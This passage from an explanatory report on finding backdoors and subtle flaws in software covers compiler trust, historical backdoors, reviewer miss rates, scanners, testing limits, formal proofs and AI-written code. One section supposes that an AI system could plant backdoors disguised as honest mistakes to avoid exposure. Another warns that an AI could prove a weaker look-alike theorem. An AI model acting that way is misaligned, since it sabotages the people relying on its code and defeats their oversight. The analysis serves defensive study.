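1. They compile A's source with T, a compiler that somebody else wrote independently. The result, X, should behave as A's source prescribes, although its machine code differs from A's because T chooses different instructions.
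2. They use X to compile A's source again, which produces Y.
3. They compare Y, bit by bit, with the copy of A that everyone uses.

If A is clean, X and A do the same job, so they must produce identical output from identical source, and Y matches A. If A has Thompson's alterations and T does not, Y lacks them and doesn't match A. Wheeler tried the method on GCC, a major C compiler, which passed, and on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, which failed. T can have other bugs as long as it translates A's source correctly and lacks the same corruption. An attacker would therefore have to tamper with both compilers in compatible ways, so the method's reliability depends on how independent they are.

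It also requires a compiler that gives the same output every time. Many build processes don't, because they record details such as the date or a folder name. Developers at Debian and elsewhere have spent more than a decade removing these differences, so that separate parties can build a program from the same source and check that the result exactly matches the published file. These reproducible builds expose a tampered build machine, but by themselves they don't rule out Thompson's attack, since everyone might be using the same corrupt compiler.

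Both techniques show that a program matches its source, but the source itself may be malicious. Juniper's altered Q was in the source, and Dual_EC's weakness was in the specification. Anyone who rebuilt XZ from the released package would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing that package with the public repository would have revealed a difference, as BitMover's comparison did in 2003. But released packages routinely include generated files that the repository lacks, so somebody would have had to pick out the malicious difference from many harmless ones.

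### How many are still hidden?

The known cases can't show what share of backdoors is ever found, because they came to light only when an attacker slipped up, a document leaked or somebody happened to look. If these four were the only backdoors ever exposed, the public record would be the same whether half of all backdoors are found, which would leave about four hidden, or one in twenty is, which would leave about 76.

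Expert scrutiny uncovered Dual_EC's weakness and Juniper's altered Q. The Dual_EC finding changed nothing until the leaks, and the altered Q went undetected for more than three years. Juniper has not explained what prompted the review that found it. Freund's discovery owed more to luck, though perhaps not only to luck, since many people run test versions of Linux and any of them might investigate odd behaviour. That helps only when a backdoor has side effects. As Checkoway and colleagues point out, Juniper's had none that an outsider could observe, whereas Debian's weak keys could be noticed because they repeated.

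### Would the risk of exposure restrain an AI system?

Human attackers have reasons not to try planting a backdoor. McVoy thought it close to impossible to add the 2003 lines to BitKeeper itself unnoticed, and said that anyone who tried could be identified and "tarred and feathered". The intruder avoided that route. Jia Tan spent more than two years building a false identity that became useless on the day Freund wrote to the mailing list. The risk of exposure and wasted work probably reduces the number of attempts, although nobody has measured by how much.

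Few of them apply to an AI system. It has no career or liberty to lose, and it doesn't need two years to earn trust if a company lets it change code on its first day. The same model can work on thousands of projects at once, so each attempt takes little effort. Its changes would also arrive through the approved route, as Jia Tan's did, so a comparison with the approved copy would find nothing wrong. The risk of exposure has not always stopped AI agents from submitting malicious code.

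Exposure could in one respect be worse for an AI system than for a person. Copies of a model share the same training, so one proven backdoor would cast doubt on everything the model had written, and its developers might retrain or withdraw it. A system that pursued long-term aims and took this into account would have reason to be cautious. But it could still choose flaws that pass for honest mistakes, so deterrence would mainly remove blatant backdoors, which are the easiest to prove deliberate. Deterrence would also not prevent flaws that come from tampering or training without the system weighing the risk of exposure.

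## How many known flaws do human reviewers find?

By planting flaws in work under review, researchers can measure how often reviewers miss them, which can't be learned from how long flaws last. In two such experiments, from 2021 and 2022, between 35 and 97 percent of reviewers missed a given security flaw when nobody had asked them to look for one.

In an earlier experiment, from 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds, including SQL injection. None found all seven, but that would be likely even if each developer had an even chance of finding each flaw. Such a reviewer would have only a 1 in 128 chance of finding all seven, so 30 of them would produce no perfect score about 79 percent of the time. More experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to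 report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater readiness to report possible flaws.

### One mistake in two forms

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people a code change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. Of them, 105 had at least three years' professional experience. The code accepted user input without checking it, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two versions of this mistake.

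In one version, the code pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection. Of the 80 people who reviewed it, 52 (65 percent) found the flaw. In the other, the code multiplied a price by the number of holiday days an employee wanted to buy, without checking that the number was positive. An employee who bought minus five days would receive money instead of paying. Only 14 of 66 reviewers (21 percent) found this flaw.

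Both flaws were visible in the code and are easy to fix. But SQL injection is a textbook attack that many developers recognise on sight, whereas reviewers of the second version had to think of the attack themselves.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, a warning that reviewers at work seldom get. They did not say what kind, and they invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the negative number, but 60 of the 146 never found their flaw, including 45 of the 66 whose code had the negative number.

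The code also contained a bug of a kind that reviewers routinely look for, and only 76 of the 146 people found it. They were no more likely to find the vulnerability than the people who missed the bug.

### Asking for a security review

Reviewers often look for problems other than security flaws. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on. Only about 1 percent of review comments on the Chromium browser concerned possible security flaws, according to Braz and colleagues' account of *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016).

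In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested whether an instruction would help reviewers find flaws. They gave 150 people a 160-line change for registering users of a web service and told them to assume that it compiled and passed all its tests. The code had two flaws. It wrote sensitive account details to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

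| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Review for security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Review for security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Review for security, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Detection of the MD5 flaw roughly tripled, from 21 percent without the instruction to 62 percent across the three groups that received it. The researchers write that the instruction made people eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws, so neither was obscure. One participant who missed the MD5 flaw had assumed that there would be "some separate security assessment".

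Neither checklist made a significant difference, even though the researchers had tailored the shorter one to the flaws in the code. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. The results support only part of Black and colleagues' advice to guide reviewers with specific questions, because telling people what sort of problem to look for helped a great deal, but also giving them the questions had no detectable further effect.

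The volunteers in both experiments were reviewing unfamiliar code, with nothing at stake except a $5 donation to charity, so they may have been less careful than people reviewing their own project. On the other hand, the researchers excluded anyone who skipped the review, the changes were short and self-contained, and nobody had tried to hide the flaws. A saboteur who had read the 2021 results would choose the negative number over the SQL injection, because reviewers missed it more often.

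### What reviewers caught and missed in a real project

Reviewers catch security flaws in everyday work. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) identifies 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects. In *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (2023), Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and the programming language PHP, and found that reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of weakness. These counts don't measure how much reviewers missed.

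Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared cases where reviewers caught security flaws with cases where they missed them in Chromium OS, an operating system whose developers must have every change reviewed. Among 404,878 reviews, they found 516 in which a reviewer had caught a flaw. They also traced 374 reviews in which people had approved a change that was later found to contain one.

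The researchers found the caught flaws by searching comments for 105 security keywords and the escaped ones through the project's bug tracker. The relative size of the two groups depends on how well each search worked, and neither group includes flaws that nobody has found yet, so the escaped share (374 of 890, or 42 percent) doesn't measure how often reviewers miss flaws. The differences between kinds of flaw are more informative.

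| Kind of flaw | Caught in review | Escaped review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Missing or faulty input check | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers tended to catch flaws they could recognise from a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding more of the program. The keyword search may exaggerate this difference, because a reviewer who spots a race condition will probably write the word "race", while one who spots a missing input check might only ask what happens if the number is negative. Still, the poor result for input checks fits the 2021 experiment.

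Race conditions look easy to catch here, so the long-lived ones in Pebblebed's count of Linux bugs may be the few that reviewers missed.

Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when a change touched more directories. Paul and colleagues were surprised to find that people who had done more reviews were also more likely to miss flaws, perhaps because they were overloaded or received the harder changes. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, although earlier work on formal inspections, summarised by di Biase and colleagues, had found it to be one of the most important factors. Extra reviewers could still have a real benefit that the Chromium OS result doesn't show, if the project assigned more people to its riskiest changes.

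### What a second and third reviewer add

If three reviewers each find half of all flaws and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent.

Now suppose that one fifth of the flaws are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because they learned the same textbook attacks, while each still finds half of the total. Each reviewer then finds 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent, of the visible flaws and misses 37.5 percent. All three miss 0.375³, or 5.3 percent, of the visible flaws, which is 4.2 percent of the total. With the invisible fifth included, they miss about 24 percent of all flaws, nearly twice as many as before.

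| Reviewers | Flaws missed if misses are independent | Flaws missed if one fifth are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 3% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

Anyone who measured a single reviewer would get 50 percent in both cases and couldn't tell which column applied.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if no flaw is invisible, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Take a program with equal numbers of the two flaws from the 2021 experiment. One reviewer would miss 57 percent of them on average. Three reviewers working separately would miss 4 percent of the SQL injections and 49 percent of the negative numbers, or 27 percent overall. More than nine tenths of what they missed would be negative numbers. If the two flaws were equally hard to find, three reviewers would miss only 18 percent (57 percent cubed).

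Changing what reviewers look for can achieve more than adding reviewers. In the 2022 experiment, 46 percent of people who had only the security instruction found the log flaw. At that rate, there would be at least a 95 percent chance that at least one of five independent reviewers would find it. Without the instruction, only 1 of 33 people (3 percent) found it, so reaching the same chance would take about 98 reviewers. That estimate is very rough because it rests on one person's success.

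### When the amount of code doubles

Participants in these experiments had one short change to read and as much time as they wanted. AI tools are making that situation less common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review before they join the main code.

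The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company also had more active developers by then, so its total volume rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times the earlier level, which doubled the load on each. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

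The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. A rough calculation from these shares suggests that the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

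A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. Reviewers also did not review AI-written code more lightly than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the rate of comments is far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

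### Why flat revert rates settle little

Quality did not visibly collapse at the company that He and colleagues studied. Developers merged 85 percent of pull requests into the main code, down from 91 percent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Reverts should have become more common if lighter review had let through many changes that broke things immediately.

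Subtle flaws are different, because somebody has to notice a flaw before anyone can revert it. If the vulnerabilities that developers eventually fix last four years on average, as in the data of Alexopoulos and colleagues, developers would fix only about 19 percent of them within the first ten months. Suppose the share of changes containing such a flaw doubled from one in 100 to two in 100. Even if developers eventually discovered every flaw and immediately reverted the faulty change, the revert rate after ten months would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points. The real effect would be smaller still, since much of the AI-written code was only a few months old and developers often repair a flaw with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

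The researchers estimate that AI adoption, at its April 2026 level, increased each developer's bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old mistakes or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to make a bug fix than to add a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

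### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the change added more than a million lines. The work took 11 days. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that about 64 Claude instances ran in parallel and that the work cost roughly $165,000.

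At an assumed rate of 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 2,700 hours to read as many lines as the original contained. The million lines of the change would take 5,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years of 40-hour weeks. Skimming at 1,000 lines an hour would still take 25 weeks, and finishing within the 11 days would mean reading more than one line a second without sleeping.

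Sumner relied on other checks. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, had it try them on three files, and then monitored the output for most of the 11 days. When he found a mistake, he changed the process that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. Two instances of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning. One flagged that the new code would free a block of memory while another part of the program was still using it, and that the block would then be freed again. The code had compiled and looked plausible.

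Bun's developers had written its tests in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so the same tests, with about a million comparisons, also worked on the new version. The port was an unusually favourable case because the old program provided a reference for what the new one should do, which most new software lacks. Even so, a faithful translation would carry over any mistake in the old program's logic, and tests based on the old behaviour would not catch it.

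Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version since a release on 17 June. A post by Willison (2026) three weeks later includes the remark that "barely anyone noticed". That is good evidence against frequent crashes, but much weaker evidence against a flaw like Heartbleed, which had no visible effect on ordinary users for two years.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to keep people in control of work they can't read in full. Independent auditors would pick a sample of contributions and ask the people responsible to explain each one without help from AI. If they couldn't explain a contribution, development that depended on it would stop until they could. Such an audit might well have exposed an engineer who approved code without reading it. But people can understand code and still miss its flaws. The holiday program was short enough for most developers to explain line by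 line, yet 52 of the 66 people who reviewed the version with the negative number missed the flaw the first time.

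## What can tests, automated analysis and formal proof rule out?

Developers rely more on automated checks as AI tools produce more code than people can read, because the checks run the same way on every file. What a clean result rules out depends on the check. A long run of passed tests is evidence that a program rarely fails on ordinary inputs, and a scanner finds some of the mistakes its makers anticipated. A formal proof can cover every input, but it only proves a specific statement about the program, and someone still has to read that statement to judge whether it is the right one.

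### The 3/N rule

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester tries *N* inputs drawn at random from the same mix. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^N. The tester can rule out any *p* that would give a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest *p* that remains satisfies:

- (1 − p)^N = 0.05
- N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3
- p ≈ 3/N, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small

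If a program passes a thousand tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3 in a thousand, with 95 percent confidence. After a million passes, the limit is about 3 in a million. The 95 percent means that a program with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 of every 100 test runs of that length. The chance that this particular program is that good isn't necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how good the author's programs usually are.

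The rule holds only if the test inputs resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. For example, a billion tests on present-day dates would never expose the leap-year error.

If only one input in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, triggers a flaw, a million random tests have about a 0.02 percent chance of finding it. The 3/N rule still holds, since the true failure rate is far below 3 in a million. But an attacker who knows the trigger can send it every time, as anyone who knew of the FFmpeg flaw could have done with a specially built video.

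More random testing can find a short trigger but becomes impractical for a longer one. About 13 billion random tests (three times 2^32) have a 95 percent chance of hitting a 32-bit trigger, and a computer that runs a million tests a second would finish them in under four hours. If a saboteur adds four bytes to the trigger, making it 64 bits long, the same computer would need about 1.75 million years for the same chance of hitting it.

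### Failures too rare to test for

Some accidental failures are also too rare for testing to measure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as aircraft controls, which are usually required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. At one failure per billion ten-hour flights, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy of the software, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one per billion flights, they would need about 3 billion flights without a failure (by the 3/N rule), which would take three times as long as the average wait for a first failure.

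Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

Engineers can also run several separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in 100,000. If their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in 10 billion. If 1 percent of each version's failures come from a mistake that all three share, the rate of joint failure is at least one in 10 million, more than 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low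 rates. The same problem arises when reviewers' misses are correlated.

The limit is less severe for systems that receive few inputs. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second. For a system that receives one a day, where each test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives about 16 months of testing instead of a million years. That figure assumes that each answer can be checked immediately, but checking can take much longer than running the program. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably impractical in many others.

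### When the tests themselves are wrong

The 3/N rule works only if the tests can detect a failure. In 2026, OpenAI audited two popular AI coding benchmarks and found that their tests often graded code incorrectly.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its solution works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and discarding those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

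OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4 percent, and most of these faults would cause the tests to reject working solutions. Because OpenAI selected for difficulty, this rate doesn't apply to all 500 problems. But even if the other 362 had no faults, about 16 percent of the full set would be faulty, even though three experts had approved each problem.

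In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked work that the description didn't ask for. One description asked for a single repair to a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that made three.

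Tests that reject good work, like tests that accept flawed work, can make a pass misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software, so it passed partly from memory.

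OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4 percent), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent. An independent audit described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

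Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. The agents put these at 4.1 percent of the benchmark (roughly 30 tasks) and the engineers at 9.4 percent (roughly 69). Both figures may be low, because a test that wrongly accepts a solution produces a pass, which doesn't give people a reason to investigate as a failure would. The filter examined models' attempts, but it relied partly on records of their failures.

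The best models pass 80.3 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. If about 30 percent of the tasks have tests or instructions that OpenAI considers faulty, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be faulty ones that these models pass. A model could pass a faulty task because the tests are weak, because it memorized the solution, or through a lucky guess, and we can't tell which from the score.

### How many flaws do scanners find?

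Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, in *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities*, ran three widely used commercial scanners on short programs from a test suite made by the NSA. Each program has one flawed function and at least one similar function without the flaw. They used 21,265 programs in C or C++ and 7,516 in Java, and included only types of flaw that all three scanners were designed to find.

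| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++: flawed functions caught | 25% | 32% | 59% |
| C/C++: sound functions flagged | 35% | 12% | 7% |
| Java: flawed functions caught | 14% | 26% | 3% |
| Java: sound functions flagged | 10% | 19% | 1% |

For 6 of the 22 types of C/C++ flaw and 2 of the 19 Java types, none of the three tools caught a single example. The paper's summary reports this as all three tools missing 27 percent of C/C++ vulnerabilities and 11 percent of Java ones, but those percentages are shares of types. The six C/C++ types include infinite loops and the use of a wrong operator, and they make up under 5 percent of the C/C++ test programs.

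The share of individual flaws that escaped all three tools can be much higher. In Java, the tools caught 14, 26 and 3 percent of flaws. Together they caught at most about 43 percent, even if no two caught the same flaw, so more than half escaped every tool. For C/C++, the table is consistent with anywhere from about 5 to 41 percent escaping all three. Using more tools doesn't solve the problem. In an NSA trial the researchers cite, which used eight or nine tools per language, 21 percent of C/C++ flaws and 27 percent of Java flaws escaped them all.

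Such tools raise false alarms and still miss many flaws because no program can decide correctly, for every other program, whether it contains a given kind of flaw. Suppose a function fetches item *n* from a list, and *n* comes from another file that the scanner can't fully follow. If the scanner warns whenever it can't show that *n* is in range, it will flag many functions whose callers have already checked. If it doesn't warn in such cases, it will miss the functions whose callers haven't checked. The scanner's makers have to choose, and the Java results show two different choices. Tool C flagged almost no sound code and almost no flawed code, while tool B caught more flaws but raised many more false alarms.

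Better analysis can catch more flaws and raise fewer false alarms at the same time, as tool C did in C/C++. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi are too harsh in describing detection rates near or below 50 percent as comparable to random guessing or worse. A coin toss would also flag half of the sound functions, and tool C flagged only 7 percent of them. Tool A flagged sound C/C++ functions more often than it caught flawed ones, partly because of how warnings were scored. A warning on a flawed function counted only if it named the right kind of flaw or a closely related one, while any warning on a sound function counted as a false alarm.

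False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary code, where flaws are rarer than in the test suite. Suppose 1 function in 100 is flawed and a developer runs tool C on 10,000 functions written in C. At the rates in the table, the tool would catch 59 of the 100 flawed functions and also flag 693 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about 8 percent of its warnings would be correct.

The researchers also tried the scanners on old versions of three real programs with 44 known vulnerabilities between them. Tool A found the most, 8 of the 44, and produced 20,774 warnings. One person spending five minutes on each warning would need about 43 working weeks to read them all. Three of its eight finds are doubtful, because the tool gave the same warnings after developers had fixed the flaws.

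Developers often can't tell which warnings are false. In a study at the telecoms company Ericsson that the paper cites, they recognised only 37.5 percent of false alarms as false. Changing sound code to clear a false alarm can introduce a flaw, as happened when Debian's maintainers edited OpenSSL. In the West Virginia experiment, a clean scan was weak evidence that the code was sound, though the tools date from 2015 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

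### What a proof is about

A formal proof can cover every input to a program, including the one in 4.3 billion that a saboteur picked as a trigger. A 64-bit trigger is no harder to cover than a 32-bit one. The honesty of the proof's author also matters less than with other checks, because in well-designed systems a small program called a kernel rechecks every step. The proof can therefore come from an unreliable person or an untrusted AI system.

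A formal proof about a program applies to a model of the machine, and the real machine may differ from that model. For example, programmers often find the midpoint of two positions in a list by adding them and dividing by 2. This is easy to prove correct for whole numbers of any size, but many programs store positions as signed 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If the positions are 1.5 billion and 2 billion, their sum wraps round to a negative number, and the calculated midpoint is negative too. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't rule out this error because it assumes that numbers have no size limit.

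People who rely on a verified program also trust things that the proof doesn't cover. These include the statement of what the program should do, the model of the machine, the kernel, and usually the compiler, the hardware and any unproved code that the program calls. Searches for bugs in real verified software suggest that the proved parts are far more reliable than the rest.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs they translate. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

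CompCert was one of the compilers tested, but its wrong translations came from an early stage that the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed those errors, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more in the version then under development. The researchers had found wrong translations in the middle stages of all the other compilers, but not in CompCert's.

They also found that CompCert's model of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, the compiler produced instructions that the processor couldn't represent. The next tool in the chain rejected them, so no faulty program resulted.

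In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems in which several computers have to agree on shared data. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The bugs were in specifications, verification tools and the code connecting the proved parts to the operating system and the network, and none was in the verified protocols. Ordinary tests at those boundaries could catch many such bugs, so verified software still needs testing.

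Neither study shows that proved code is free of flaws. Each could find only failures that its tests triggered and detected, and the 3/N rule also applies to tests using random C programs.

A proof also gives no protection against a weakness in the specification itself, such as the one in Dual_EC_DRBG.

### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

A theorem in pure mathematics doesn't depend on a model of a machine, so there are fewer things to trust. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results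 have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

OpenAI warned that some of the 722 manuscripts it released might contain errors. It withdrew three of them in under 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions.

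Lean's kernel catches mistakes such as a wrong sign, because the next step no longer follows. Without that check, human readers have to find them. Accounts differ on who found the problems in OpenAI's math papers. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

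Reading the rest will be slow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

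Where a Lean proof exists, a person has much less to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an August 2026 release in which OpenAI presented ten results in 249 pages, with a formal proof of each. A computer can recheck such proofs mechanically, but people still have to read the statements and the definitions they use. They should also look at the list of axioms, which Lean can print, because an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom.

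A theorem's statement is quicker to read than its proof, but it is easy to misread. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is a true theorem because there are no such primes. The same problem can be harder to spot in a long list of technical conditions that nothing satisfies. Symbols can also mislead. For the natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what a mathematician would assume. The kernel accepts a valid proof of either kind of statement. It also can't determine whether a result is new or important, according to Techno-Science.

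These dangers grow if the same AI system writes both the theorem statement and the proof. If the system can't prove the intended theorem, it may be able to prove a weaker one that looks much the same, and the result would pass every automatic check.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with an accompanying Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, so the error is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer has checked only one, and mathematicians still have to verify the one in the paper by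 reading it.

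## How often does AI-written code pass its tests and remain unsafe?

On coding tasks where security is easy to get wrong, about half or more of the working code that AI systems write is insecure. In one result from September 2026, 87 percent of a model's solutions worked, but only 37 percent both worked and were secure. These rates don't apply to AI-written code in general, because the researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had made a security mistake.

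### Tests the agent never sees

In most of these studies, researchers ask an AI agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) to write a feature. They run functional tests to check that the feature works, then security tests, which the agent has never seen, to check that the feature doesn't allow anything it shouldn't. Code that passes the functional tests but fails the security tests would probably have gone into use.

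Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from real vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI system and accepting the result with little review. For each task, the researchers took a change that had fixed a vulnerability and worked backwards:

1. They restored the version from just before the fix, which still contained the flaw.
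2. They used an AI agent to delete the affected feature and write a request for it that didn't mention the flaw.
3. They gave the request and the incomplete project to the agent they were testing.
4. They ran the project's functional tests on the result, followed by the tests that the developers had added with the fix.

Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. People also checked every security test and rewrote those that accepted only one way of writing the feature. This left 186 tasks from 100 projects, with an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests per task.

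One task concerned Django, software for building websites. The agent had to write a function that compares a password with the stored one. If the password was missing or unusable, the agent's function immediately reported no match. That result is correct, so the function passed the functional tests. But Django's secure version first runs a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. Without that delay, an attacker can time the replies and work out which usernames exist.

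SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working code. It produced working solutions for 106 of the 186 tasks (57.0 percent), but only 22 (11.8 percent of all tasks) were also secure. The widely quoted figure that 79.3 percent of working solutions were insecure describes only this pairing of agent and model. Across the 12 pairings tested, the insecure share ranged from 59 to 86 percent. SWE-agent running Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of solutions that were both working and secure, at 12.9 percent of tasks.

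These agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues also told SWE-agent which category of flaw each task involved, the number of secure solutions rose only from 22 to 28, and working solutions fell from 106 to 103. When the agent had to pick the likely categories itself, it produced 27 secure solutions but only 93 working ones.

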